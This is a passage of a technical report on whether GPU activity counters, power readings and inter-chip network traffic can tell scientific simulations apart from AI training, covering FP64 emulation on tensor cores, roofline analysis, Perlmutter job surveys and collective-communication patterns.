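The row that HPL itself matches is less certain, because it depends on which counter includes FP64 work done on tensor cores. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have been able to multiply FP64 matrices on their tensor cores since the A100 of 2020, and a fast version of HPL uses them. If the tensor counter includes this work, HPL matches row 2 before the tool reaches row 4. If only the FP64 counter includes it, the tool correctly places HPL in row 4. Anyone who builds a detector on these counters needs to check this by running HPL on the chip concerned.

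Moving the FP64 row to the top would fix the problem with HPL in either case, as long as the FP64 counter registers the work. It would not help with HPL-MxP or with scientific programs that need FP64 accuracy but get it without FP64 hardware.

### Double precision from short numbers

In 2012, Ozaki and colleagues proposed a way to multiply matrices accurately by splitting them into less precise pieces. Programmers have since adapted this Ozaki scheme to tensor cores. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, describes three steps:

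1. Slice each matrix into several matrices whose entries are short enough for the tensor cores.
2. Multiply every slice of the first matrix by every slice of the second. The slices are so short that these products and their sums fit into the tensor core's accumulator without any rounding.
3. Scale the results back to their proper sizes and add them in high precision.

As an example, suppose that the hardware can only multiply two-digit numbers, and the task is to compute 1234 × 4321 + 5678 × 8765, which is one entry of a matrix product. Slicing gives 12 and 34, 43 and 21, 56 and 78, and 87 and 65. The hardware then computes four short sums:

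- high × high: 12 × 43 + 56 × 87 = 5,388
- high × low: 12 × 21 + 56 × 65 = 3,892
- low × high: 34 × 43 + 78 × 87 = 8,248
- low × low: 34 × 21 + 78 × 65 = 5,784

Recombining them gives 5,388 × 10,000 + (3,892 + 8,248) × 100 + 5,784 = 55,099,784, which is the exact answer, even though the multiplications had only used numbers of at most two digits.

Emulation takes many multiplications, and their number grows with the square of the number of slices. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, while an FP8 number has about four. Mukunoki calculates that a full FP64 product takes at least 121 multiplications in FP8 for all but the largest matrices. In FP16 it takes between 25 and 196, with longer sums needing more because they fill the accumulator sooner and so require thinner slices.

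A newer version, Ozaki-II, works with remainders instead of slices. The remainders after dividing by 5 and by 7 identify any whole number from 0 to 34, and more divisors extend the range. The program scales the matrices to whole numbers, multiplies the remainders separately for each divisor and then reconstructs the answer. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) describes a method that needs 12 divisors with three FP8 multiplications each, or 36 in all.

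Doing 36 multiplications in place of one is worthwhile only because chipmakers have put so much more hardware into the short formats. Uchino and colleagues list the peak speeds of recent NVIDIA GPUs, here in trillions of operations per second (INT8 is an 8-bit whole-number format):

| GPU | FP64 | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 150 | 4,500 |
| Rubin | 33 | 250 | 17,500 |

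On the B300, which NVIDIA rebalanced towards AI, FP8 is almost 4,000 times as fast as native FP64.

### Emulation in everyday software

Scientists don't have to write the emulation themselves or change their existing programs. Most GPU codes call NVIDIA's cuBLAS library to multiply matrices, and NVIDIA added FP64 emulation to it in October 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*, the library inspects the matrices and chooses how many bits it needs to match native accuracy. If emulation would be slower or unsafe, it uses the FP64 hardware instead.

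NVIDIA reports speedups for two codes that compute the behaviour of electrons in materials. Quantum Espresso ran 1.5 times as fast from start to finish on a server GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, with the automatic setting. It ran nearly three times as fast when the testers reduced the precision to 39 bits, and the results were still consistent to 12 digits. BerkeleyGW also ran faster while staying within its accepted error. The ecTrans library, which transforms data for a European weather-forecasting model, uses 32-bit numbers. Emulating these on tensor cores with BF16, one of the formats that AI developers use for training, made its matrix products 2.4 times as fast.

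NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell chips in the first two rows of the table, list about 33 trillion native FP64 operations per second and about 200 trillion for emulated matrix multiplication. Matsuoka (2026), who directs the computational science centre of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, quotes both figures in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*. He takes the second as a sign that NVIDIA has made emulation its official route to fast FP64 matrix work. Using his own model, he estimates Rubin's ceiling at 473 trillion. He suspects that the difference is lost because the chip's ordinary arithmetic units have to convert numbers to and from the short format.

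If the tensor cores on a Rubin GPU sit idle whenever the conversion holds them up, they might be active only about 42% of the time. Under the Kempner rule, that is too low for row 2 ("tensor-heavy compute") but more than enough for row 3 ("tensor compute"), which comes before the FP64 row. As the software improved, an emulated FP64 job would move from row 3 to row 2 and would never be classed as science.

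National laboratories are preparing for emulation, though not all of their new machines will depend on it. According to Matsuoka, the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for accurate FP64 work on AI-centred hardware. *TACC Explores Mixed Precision And FP64 Emulation For HPC With Horizon* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) reports that the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university centre, plans to explore emulation on its new machine, Horizon. The Discovery system in the United States and Alice Recoque in Europe will instead use the MI430X, a GPU that AMD promises will support FP64 in hardware. TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* gives its speed as 288 trillion operations per second, more than Rubin reaches by emulation, and says shipments will start in early 2027.

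### AMD's objections

AMD objects to emulation mainly on accuracy. Its representative Malaya, quoted in TechBriefly (2026), accepts that the method does well on some problems but says it breaks down on materials science, combustion and banded linear systems. These problems are often ill-conditioned, so a small error in the input or an intermediate result becomes a large error in the answer. He adds that NVIDIA's algorithms don't fully follow the floating-point standard because they mishandle negative zero, infinity and the code for an invalid result. In AMD's data, emulation also uses about twice as much memory for the matrices.

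AMD sells the competing hardware, but the objections are specific enough to check. NVIDIA's automatic setting answers part of the first one, since it uses more bits when the input requires them and can return to native arithmetic. Quantum Espresso, itself a materials-science code, kept its accuracy. But NVIDIA's guarantee covers only one matrix multiplication at a time. Malaya is worried about errors building up over a whole program, and a few successful codes don't rule that out. Extra bits also slow the computation, so emulation may lose its speed advantage on difficult problems. The dispute matters for training detection because it affects how many scientists will switch to emulation and how soon.

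### FP64 activity as a sign of science

As emulation spreads, FP64 activity will become a weaker sign of scientific computing, though this is an inference from these developments and not a measured result. High FP64 activity will still be evidence against large-scale AI training, which makes little use of FP64. But low FP64 activity alongside busy tensor cores will no longer be strong evidence of AI training, because a materials code that calls a recent cuBLAS can produce the same reading. A software update could even move a user from row 4 to row 2 while they run the same program on the same input.

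The effect should be strongest for codes that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. cuBLAS keeps small multiplications on the native units, and many simulations hardly multiply matrices at all. Matsuoka argues that FP8 could eventually serve most of these as well, partly because the B300's native FP64 is now so slow that it limits even programs that used to be limited by memory speed. In his example, a grid calculation in which each cell needs only its neighbours' values, the memory could supply data for 4 trillion operations per second, but the FP64 units can perform only 1.3 trillion. His argument rests on a performance model, however, and he concedes two exceptions. Sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, do better on native FP64 for now. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many physics codes use, would take about five to seven times as long in emulation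 as they would if memory speed were the only limit. How much of a centre's work could switch to emulation therefore depends on its mix of codes, which operators can estimate from counter surveys such as the one on the US supercomputer Perlmutter.

For now, a counter that separates INT8 activity from FP8 and FP16 could help distinguish some emulated FP64 work from AI training. NVIDIA's first emulation release for Blackwell does its FP64 work on INT8 tensor cores, and Mukunoki notes that INT8 suits inference but not training. Heavy INT8 activity on a B200 would therefore be evidence against training. On the B300 and Rubin, however, NVIDIA has cut INT8 to a small fraction of FP8 speed, which is why Uchino and colleagues developed their FP8 method. Scientific computing that uses emulated FP64 on those chips would run on the same tensor cores and in the same number format as AI training.

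## Simulation codes as seen by accelerator counters and power sensors

Most simulations multiply large matrices far less than Linpack does. How closely their counter and power readings resemble those of training depends mainly on how much arithmetic they do per number fetched from memory. Programmers routinely measure this to find ways to make code faster, and the measurements also give a rough idea of what a training detector would register.

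### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from the GPU's memory. Adding two long lists of FP64 numbers takes one operation for every 24 bytes (two numbers in, one out), or about 0.04 operations per byte. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations but can move as few as 24n² bytes, because the chip reuses each number many times. That is n/12 operations per byte, or 100 for matrices with 1,200 rows.

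The roofline model uses this number to set an upper limit on a program's speed. If a chip can perform P operations and move B bytes per second, a program with arithmetic intensity I can reach at most

speed = the smaller of P and B × I.

On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit rises and then runs flat, like a roof. The corner, at I = P/B, is called the ridge point. Programs to its left are memory-bound, because their arithmetic units wait for data, and programs to its right are compute-bound.

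NVIDIA's A100 can perform up to 9.7 trillion ordinary FP64 operations per second and move about 1.56 trillion bytes per second to or from memory, so its ridge point for FP64 is 6.2 operations per byte. A grid calculation that does half an operation per byte can use at most 8% of that FP64 speed. The ridge point is much higher for 16-bit work on tensor cores. In a test run in NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a manual for its GPU monitoring software, an A100 sustained about 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 163 for every byte its memory can deliver.

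The ridge differs between chips, so the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on another (*KernelSight-LM*, 2026). A code's intensity can also differ between chips. *Astrophysics on GPUs* (2026) reports that the intensity of the astrophysics code AGILE was 4.4 times as high on an A100 as on AMD's MI250X, probably because the A100's larger cache reduced memory traffic. AGILE was memory-bound on both, but close to the ridge on the A100.

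### Where scientific codes fall

Most climate and fluid codes are memory-bound, as ICON is. *Towards Portability at Scale* (2025) found that the main routines of a shallow-water solver were memory-bound on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, though some were closer to compute-bound on the NVIDIA chips. Shorter number formats could bring such codes closer to compute-bound. *Thread-safe lattice Boltzmann for high-performance computing on GPUs* (2023) suggests storing fluid data in 16 bits while calculating in 32, which would reduce the bytes moved but not the arithmetic.

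Some simulation codes are exceptions. In the Minos study, Jain and colleagues also measured how heavily each program used the arithmetic units and memory of an A100 GPU. The turbulence code M-PSDNS was compute-intensive, and LULESH, a test program for shock waves, used both heavily.

Molecular dynamics involves a lot of arithmetic because each atom interacts with many neighbours. The widely used code LAMMPS was compute-intensive in Jain and colleagues' test with a standard model of metals. But *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports that a LAMMPS simulation with a model of chemical reactions was memory-bound on a V100, an older GPU. The simulation kept the memory 42 times as busy as the image classifier ResNet did, and the median power of its jobs never exceeded 180 watts. Plain matrix multiplication often reached the same chip's power limit. A detector's designer therefore can't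 assign all molecular dynamics to one position on the roofline.

Lattice quantum chromodynamics (lattice QCD) computes the behaviour of quarks and gluons on a four-dimensional grid in space and time. Its core operation multiplies a 3 × 3 matrix of complex numbers by a vector of three complex numbers. This takes 66 real-number operations and reads 24 real numbers, so in FP64 the arithmetic intensity is about 0.34 operations per byte, far below the A100's ridge point. In Jain and colleagues' test, the lattice QCD code MILC was indeed memory-intensive on a small grid, but it was more balanced on a larger one.

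Jain and colleagues' results show that a memory-bound reading does not rule out training. They ran a training job for the language model LLaMA2, at reduced size because of limits on running time, and it was among the memory-intensive programs.

### One month of jobs on Perlmutter

Tests of single codes don't show what a whole computing centre runs. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) surveyed 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer for open science. Perlmutter has 1,792 GPU nodes with four A100s each, and its monitoring system read the counters every ten seconds. The survey excluded staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that barely used the GPU.

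The researchers estimated intensity from the counters. If the FP64 units are active 10% of the time and the memory 40%, the GPU performs about 0.97 trillion operations and moves 0.62 trillion bytes per second. That is 1.6 operations per byte, so the sample counts as memory-bound. They classified 88% of the samples as memory-bound, then gave each job the label of most of its samples, which made 81% of jobs memory-bound.

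The formula behind this figure includes only FP64 work, so a job that trains a network entirely in 16-bit arithmetic has an FP64 intensity of zero and counts as memory-bound. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of jobs that look unlike AI. Cankur and colleagues found about the same split for the other arithmetic units, but they considered one unit at a time. The label also depends on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, not on how busy the GPU is, so a nearly idle GPU can count as either memory-bound or compute-bound.

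They also recorded which arithmetic units each job used. These are the five main combinations, with GPU utilisation as the share of time that the GPU was running anything at all:

| Units used | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Mean GPU utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 only | 33,675 | 44% | 36% |
| Tensor and FP64 | 13,721 | 18% | 50% |
| FP32 (32-bit) only | 4,485 | 6% | 34% |
| Tensor only | 4,463 | 6% | 20% |
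| Tensor and FP32 | 2,694 | 4% | 46% |

A unit counted as used if its average activity exceeded a small threshold of at least 0.5%. Most of the jobs missing from the table did not reach the threshold on any unit.

### Why tensor activity does not mean AI

About two thirds of the jobs that used tensor cores also used the FP64 units, which AI training hardly needs. One likely reason is that the A100's tensor cores can multiply FP64 matrices as well as short-format ones. This helps programs such as Abinit, which computes the behaviour of electrons in materials and does not train a network. According to *GPU acceleration of plane-wave density functional theory calculations in Abinit* (2026), its matrix multiplications run on the tensor cores of NVIDIA GPUs and are compute-bound, and one stage reaches the tensor cores' peak speed. Molecular docking, which searches for the way two molecules fit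 together, can also use tensor cores without training a network. *Scalable High-Fidelity Macromolecular Docking for GPU-Accelerated Supercomputers* (2026) describes a docking code whose energy calculation has a version for tensor cores.

NVIDIA's manual leaves unclear whether the A100's tensor counter includes this FP64 work, since it defines tensor activity by the instructions for 16-bit and integer arithmetic. For GPUs from the H100 generation onward, *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists separate tensor readings for integer, double-precision (FP64) and half-precision work, and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* adds one for FP8. These readings would distinguish Abinit's native FP64 work from training, but not FP64 work that software emulates in shorter number formats.

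The tensor-only jobs seem the most likely to be AI, but Cankur and colleagues warn that some of them did use other units, just too little to pass the threshold. Tensor-only jobs also spread their work unevenly over their GPUs. The survey's measure of unevenness is 0 if all GPUs are equally busy, 0.5 if two of four do all the work and 0.75 if one does. The median for tensor-only jobs was 0.56, whereas a large training run would score close to 0.

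NVIDIA counts a GPU's main processing blocks as active even while their work is waiting for memory. A memory-bound simulation can therefore show high activity on the counter for these blocks while the GPU's arithmetic units do little.

### Steady use and power draw

Training also keeps a GPU steadily busy when its activity is averaged over ten-second samples, so steadiness might be a better clue. *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, Cankur's dissertation, compared Perlmutter jobs from 2023 whose submission commands contained words such as "pytorch" or "training" with all the others. It measured how far a GPU's average utilisation fell short of its own peak. The jobs with AI keywords clustered around a shortfall of 20%, and the others around 90%. Cankur acknowledges that the keywords are a crude label, and they also mix training with inference.

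A heavily used GPU is almost necessarily steady, because an average above 70% can't be far below a peak of at most 100%. In the 2025 survey, 89% of the jobs with utilisation above 70% had a shortfall of less than 30%, whatever they were computing. Steadiness therefore distinguishes AI from the many light or intermittent jobs at a centre, but probably not from a well-tuned simulation that runs for hours.

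Power draw also varied widely. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) examined 118,276 Perlmutter jobs from July 2024. The jobs' peak power averaged 244 watts, with a standard deviation of 134 watts, on GPUs rated at 400 watts.

In the 2025 survey, memory-bound jobs typically consumed more energy than compute-bound jobs for the same number of GPU-hours. Cankur and colleagues suggest that moving data uses more energy than arithmetic. The way they labeled jobs allows two other explanations. The compute-bound jobs were mostly intermittent, with a median shortfall of 89%, so their GPUs were often doing little. The memory-bound group would also include any AI jobs that worked hard in formats other than FP64. Whatever the explanation, a verifier should not assume that memory-bound simulations draw little power.

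### Grouping programs by their power spikes

Jain and colleagues measured power in much finer detail for their system, Minos. They ran 18 kinds of program, from simulations to language models, on AMD's MI300X and read the power every one to two milliseconds. At this resolution, they saw the GPU often exceed its rated power of 750 watts for a moment, which they call a power spike.

Each program's histogram counts its power readings above half the rated power, in bands a tenth of the rating wide. Grouping programs with similarly shaped histograms produced three groups, named low-spike, mixed and high-spike.

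The high-spike group contained three scientific codes (LAMMPS, LULESH and LSMS, which computes the magnetic and electronic properties of materials), the image generator Stable Diffusion, and language-model inference. All of these except LSMS exceeded the rated power in about 90% of readings, often by 25 to 40%. The group also included a training job, in which the image classifier ResNet50 was trained on ImageNet. ResNet50 and LAMMPS were the two least similar members, but a verifier who had only the group labels could not tell them apart.

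Some pairs of programs were much closer. When Jain and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model that was new to the system, its nearest match in power was MILC on the larger grid. The distance between them was 0.01, where 0 means their power histograms have the same shape. The language model was doing inference, so this isn't direct evidence that simulations can be confused with training, but it shows how little one can tell about a program's purpose from its power histogram.

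In the mixed group, DeePMD (a neural force field) and ResNet50 trained on small images responded similarly when the researchers limited the GPU's clock speed. But DeePMD may itself have been training, so the similarity is weak evidence about false alarms.

These similarities apply to histograms, which discard the order of the readings. When running LSMS, for example, a GPU spends most of its time near idle, at about 170 watts, and then does a burst of matrix inversion, in cycles that last tens of seconds. Language-model inference has no such long idle periods. The histogram leaves out everything below 375 watts, so the idle periods disappear and the bursts look like inference. (The study's summary table puts LSMS in the mixed group instead.) A detector that tracks how power changes over time would have information that Minos discards.

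Minos was designed to predict how a new program will respond to a limit on clock speed, so that operators can keep power within bounds without testing every setting. Jain and colleagues did not test whether it could detect training, so they report no false-positive rate. They also measured power only on the AMD chip and utilisation only on the NVIDIA A100, where they lacked the administrator rights to measure both.

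### The same code at different sizes

MILC changed groups when its grid grew. With 6 points along each of the four dimensions, it was memory-intensive and had few power spikes. With 24 points along three of those dimensions, it moved to the balanced group for utilisation and the mixed group for power.

Both grids are too small to make an A100 draw much power, whichever code is running. The small grid has 1,296 points and the larger one 82,944, while an A100 can keep 221,184 threads (separate strands of a program) in progress at once. With one thread per point, the small grid would fill roughly 0.6% of that capacity and the larger one 38%.

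Other programs behave similarly. *Node-Level Performance and Energy Characterization of Flagship Science Applications on SuperMUC-NG* (2026) reports that the speed and energy efficiency of LAMMPS on Intel GPUs rose steeply up to about 400,000 atoms and then levelled off. In Jain and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion and LLaMA3 also changed power groups depending on how many images or requests they processed at once. Two versions of PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, differed even when run on the same data, with one compute-intensive and the other memory-intensive.

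A verifier therefore can't clear a scientific code by comparing it with a single reference recording. Refining the grid may turn a light, memory-bound job into a heavy, steady load without any change to the program. Spreading the same problem over more GPUs would tend to have the opposite effect, because each chip gets a smaller share. Tests on small inputs are likely to make simulations look less like training than they do in production.

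### A fixed rule on arithmetic intensity

The simplest detector based on the roofline model would flag any job whose intensity lies in the range typical of training. Rahman and Tajdari tested this idea on an H100 NVL. They measured the intensity of training runs at various settings, then tested 286 configurations of non-training programs. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within the training range.

All 286 were neural-network inference. They included image classifiers, networks with shortened number formats and two phases of language-model use. The language models show why the rule fails. When a model writes its answer one token at a time, the chip fetches each 16-bit (two-byte) weight from memory and uses it for two operations, an intensity of about one operation per byte. When the model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it can use each weight 1,000 times per fetch, so the intensity approaches 1,000.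 The forward pass of training reuses weights in the same way. Rahman and Tajdari found that reading a prompt almost exactly matched the intensity of training, while writing an answer stayed memory-bound.

The test that produced the 35% included no simulations, so the figure is not a false-positive rate for scientific computing. It isn't a realistic rate for inference either, because the researchers chose settings that would be difficult cases. They conclude that a detector needs to follow how the readings change over time, as their classifier does. For simulations, the roofline measurements suggest that a fixed rule would pass most grid codes and flag those that mainly multiply large matrices, such as Abinit in its busiest stages, though nobody appears to have tested this.

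The table combines the evidence on each type of code. Cells marked M are based on measurements, with the chip named where it matters, and those marked I are inferred from how the code works. "Rating" means the chip's rated power.

| Code type | What limits it | Tensor cores | FP64 units | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate (ICON) | Memory (M, GH200) | Little used (I) | Partly busy (I) | Below the GPU's limit (M, GH200) |
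| Fluids (shallow water) | Memory (M, three makers' GPUs) | Little used (I) | Partly busy (I) | Moderate (I) |
| Shock waves (LULESH) | Arithmetic and memory (M, A100) | Little used (I) | Busy (I) | Mostly above rating (M, MI300X) |
| Molecular dynamics (LAMMPS) | Arithmetic (M, A100) or memory (M, V100) | Little used (I) | Depends on chosen precision (I) | Mostly above rating (M, MI300X); median up to 180 W (M, V100) |
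| Lattice QCD (MILC) | Memory on a small grid, both on a larger one (M, A100) | Little used (I) | Depends on chosen precision (I) | Few spikes on a small grid, mixed on a larger one (M, MI300X) |
| Electrons in materials (Abinit) | Arithmetic in matrix products, memory in some other steps (M) | Busy in matrix products (M, NVIDIA) | Depends on how the counter treats FP64 tensor work (I) | High in matrix products (I) |
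| Neural force field (DeePMD) | Arithmetic, or both, depending on the model (M, A100) | Busy (I) | Depends on chosen precision (I) | Mixed (M, MI300X) |
| AI training (ResNet50, small LLaMA2 run) | Both for ResNet50, memory for LLaMA2 (M, A100) | Busy (I) | Almost unused (I) | Mixed to mostly above rating (M, MI300X) |

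## Network traffic of simulations compared with that of training

A job that runs on many chips has to move data between them, and this traffic may help where readings from a single chip are ambiguous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists network traffic among the signals that could be used to classify workloads. It notes that large-scale training links thousands of chips with fast connections, while efficient inference needs only dozens to a few hundred. This difference helps separate training from inference, but simulations also run on thousands of linked chips. To tell simulations from training, a detector would have to examine which chips exchange data, how much and how regularly.

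Most jobs at a scientific centre are too small for their network traffic to be confused with that of training. In the Perlmutter survey, Cankur and colleagues found that 85% of GPU jobs used a single node of four GPUs, so these jobs exchanged no results between nodes. The jobs that are hard to distinguish from training are among the remaining 15%, which use a disproportionate share of the machine.

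### Traffic in a training run

In data parallelism, the simplest way to train on many chips, every chip holds a full copy of the model. A collective operation called an all-reduce adds up the chips' gradients and gives every chip the sum.

Chips often carry it out in a ring. Suppose that four chips each hold a gradient cut into four slices. Each chip sends one slice to the next chip, which adds its own version of that slice and passes the result on. After three rounds, every chip holds one slice of the finished sum. This half of the operation is a reduce-scatter. In three more rounds, the chips pass the finished slices around the ring until each chip has all four, which is an all-gather. Each chip has now sent six slices, or 1.5 times the size of its gradient. With n chips and a buffer of M bytes, each chip sends

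2 × (n − 1)/n × M bytes,

which is close to 2M for a large group. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula, and half as much for a reduce-scatter or an all-gather alone.

*Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the all-reduce as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. When the chips store a large model's weights in pieces, they run these two operations separately. One all-gather collects the weights for the forward pass and another collects them for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter gives each chip the summed gradient for its own piece. If the weights take up M bytes, each chip sends about 3M bytes, compared with 2M for an all-reduce.

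*NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) recorded the collective operations in a training run of Nemotron-4, a language model with 340 billion weights, on 2,048 H100s. Reduce-scatters carried 58.5% of the bytes and all-gathers 41.2%. All-reduces and broadcasts together carried less than 0.4%.

Training models of this size also produces traffic from tensor and pipeline parallelism. Tensor parallelism splits single layers across chips and sends so much data that developers usually keep it inside one server, where a tap on the network can't record it. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips. Each chip sends its results to the next one in the forward pass and gradients to the previous one in the backward pass. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes these pipeline messages as medium-sized in Meta's training runs. Data-parallel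 traffic is larger, but most of it overlaps with computation.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so each chip sends its tokens' intermediate results to the chips with the right experts, then receives the outputs. Both transfers are all-to-all operations, in which every chip in a group can send different data to each of the others. *MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this traffic while training Mixtral 8×7B on 128 GPUs and found that it took 33 to 55% of each iteration's time. Other kinds of AI training use all-to-all operations too. According to *HCCL* (2026), Meta's recommendation models run large ones for every batch.

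### Traffic in a simulation

Programmers call the exchange of border cells between neighbouring chips a halo exchange. Most climate, fluid and lattice codes perform one at every step. Nansamba, Namugwanya and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns*, measured the messages of three test programs on up to eight nodes:

| Program | What it computes | Processes | Average message | Largest message |
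|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke | Particle transport | 8–64, on GPUs | 87–94 kB | 17–34 MB |
| AMG2023 | Large sparse sets of equations | 8–64, on GPUs | 0.7–1.3 kB | 17–136 kB |
| Laghos | Gas dynamics | 112–896, on CPUs | 0.3–1.3 kB | 29–80 kB |

Each Kripke process exchanged data with only three or six others, depending on its place in the grid. AMG2023, a multigrid solver, works on the same problem at several levels of coarseness. On the coarsest grids of its largest CPU run, processes exchanged data with more than 100 others, but most of the data moved between near neighbours on the finer grids.

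These were small test problems, and production runs may send larger messages. *Persistent and Partitioned MPI for Stencil Communication* (2025) tests halo exchanges on 4,096 processes with messages of about 6 kB to 1.6 MB. *Co-Design and Evaluation of a CPU-Free MPI GPU Communication Abstraction and Implementation* (2026) describes medium-sized messages as critical to the performance of many scientific codes.

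Some codes need data from much further away. Spectral weather models, many turbulence codes and the calculation of electric forces in molecular dynamics use Fourier transforms, which express a field as a sum of waves. Each wave depends on values across the whole domain. A common method gives each chip a slab of the grid that is complete in two directions. The chip transforms its slab in those directions, then all the chips redistribute the data so that each has complete lines in the third. This redistribution, called a transpose, is an all-to-all operation. *A HPX Communication Benchmark* (Strack and Pflüger, 2025) tests it both as a single all-to-all and as a set of scatters, in which one process at a time sends a different piece to each of the others.

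Iterative solvers, such as the one in ICON's ocean model, also need global sums. They improve an approximate answer over many rounds and compute a few totals in each, for instance the remaining error. Every chip adds up its own part, and an all-reduce combines the results. One FP64 total takes 8 bytes.

### A worked comparison

Suppose each chip in a fluid simulation holds a block of 512 × 512 × 512 cells with five FP64 fields, such as density, energy and three components of velocity. One face of the block has 262,144 cells. At 40 bytes per cell, that is 10.5 MB, so the six faces come to 63 MB for an exchange one cell deep.

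A language model with 70 billion weights, trained with plain data parallelism and 16-bit gradients, produces 140 GB of gradients per step. The all-reduce moves about 280 GB per chip per step, about 4,450 times as much as the halo exchange. On a link that carries 50 GB per second, the halo exchange would take about a millisecond and the all-reduce 5.6 seconds.

In practice, the gap is smaller. An 80 GB H100 could not hold 140 GB of weights, so developers would split each copy of the model over several chips. Gradient traffic falls to 35 GB per chip with 8 chips per copy and to 4.4 GB with 64, although tensor and pipeline parallelism add traffic of their own. Per step, 4.4 GB is still 70 times the halo exchange. But if the simulation takes 15 steps per second and a training step lasts six seconds, the simulation sends 5.7 GB during one training step, more than the 4.4 GB of gradient traffic.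 Total traffic per hour is therefore a poor way to tell the two apart. Traffic per step is much better, but a detector has to find the steps first.

Message sizes can also make a simulation look like training. Training software divides gradients and weights into buckets, and in Jia and colleagues' runs most collectives between nodes handled 13 to 27 MB at a time. The simulation's 10.5 MB face is only slightly smaller. The collective may cross the network in even smaller pieces, because the communication library spreads it over several channels. Nansamba and colleagues measured average message sizes more than a hundred times smaller than these buckets, but a simulation that runs a large block on a modern GPU could send messages nearly as large as the buckets.

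The two kinds of traffic also scale differently with the number of chips. If the same simulation runs on eight times as many chips, each block is half as wide and its halo exchange shrinks to 16 MB. In data-parallel training, the traffic per chip hardly changes, because (n − 1)/n is already close to 1. A centre that keeps records of its users' earlier jobs could make this comparison, but an inspector who sees only one run cannot.

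### Why the name of an operation is not enough

Communication libraries can log each operation by name, and Jia and colleagues found that NVIDIA's logging tool slowed training by less than 2%. A rule that flagged every all-reduce as a sign of training would flag most simulations with an iterative solver, although their all-reduces carry a few bytes and training's carry gigabytes per step. A rule that flagged only large all-reduces would miss some training runs. In the Nemotron-4 runs, the all-reduces across all 2,048 GPUs were very small and served mainly for coordination, much like a solver's, and reduce-scatters and all-gathers carried most of the data.

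Names also come from software that the operator controls. A switch records only the start time, duration and size of a transfer and the machines it connected. In these records, even a collective can look local, since in a simple ring each chip sends only to the next one. The direction of the traffic may help distinguish a simple ring, where data moves one way, from a halo exchange, where neighbours send data to each other. Counting bytes at each chip would not show this difference, since a chip in either pattern sends about as much as it receives. On Perlmutter, the rates at which GPUs sent and received data over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a node, had a correlation of 0.99 across all jobs.

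### Which features separate the hardest pairs

The entries in the table are inferences from how the programs work and from the profiles above. "Share of time" is the part of each step that the chips spend communicating.

| Scientific job | Training it resembles | Message size and volume | Partners | Regularity | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate or fluid code | Data-parallel language model | Traffic per step helps | A few neighbours, in both directions | Little help, as both repeat | Little help |
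| Spectral code | Mixture-of-experts model | Little help | Little help | Even or uneven transfers help | Little help |
| Seismic inversion | Data-parallel training of a medium-sized network | Little help | Little help | Longer gaps between sums may help | May help |
| Training a scientific network | Training a language model | Helps if the networks differ in size | No help | No help | No help |

The share of running time spent on communication is a weak feature for distinguishing most pairs of simulation and training workloads, because it depends on the machine and on how well the programmers overlap communication with computation. Jia and colleagues say 20 to 40% is common for distributed training, and a simulation can fall in the same range.

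A spectral code can send as much data as a training run. In the 512-cubed block, one FP64 field takes up 1.07 GB, and a transpose sends nearly all of it to other chips. If the code transposes five fields and later transposes them back, each chip sends about 10.7 GB per step, compared with 63 MB for the halo exchange. Sending the transposed data over the 50 GB per second link would take 0.2 seconds. An A100's memory is about 30 times as fast as that link, so the transposes are likely to take up much of the step, as the all-to-all traffic did in Liao and colleagues' measurements.

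The evenness of the transfers is more useful for telling simulations from training. A transpose on a regular grid cuts the data into equal blocks, so each pair of chips in a group exchanges the same amount every time. In a mixture-of-experts model, the amounts depend on which experts the tokens are sent to. Liao and colleagues found heavy traffic between only some pairs of GPUs, in a pattern that changed from one iteration to the next. Developers train these models to spread the work evenly over the experts. The totals per expert did become more even during training, but the traffic between pairs of GPUs remained uneven.

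Transfers of equal size are good evidence for a spectral code. Uneven transfers are weaker evidence for training, because running an already trained mixture-of-experts model also produces them, as do simulations whose particles or grid cells move between chips. The size of the groups of chips that exchange data also does little to distinguish training from simulation. Mixture-of-experts traffic stays among the chips that hold the experts of the same layers, but many spectral codes also transpose data within small groups, namely the rows and columns of a process grid.

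A detector could also look for the gradient sums that a spectral code lacks, but these may be hard to find among the other traffic. In Mixtral's training, tensor parallelism produced 60% of the traffic and the exchange between experts 30%. Data parallelism, which uses the gradient sums, and pipeline parallelism together produced less than 6%.

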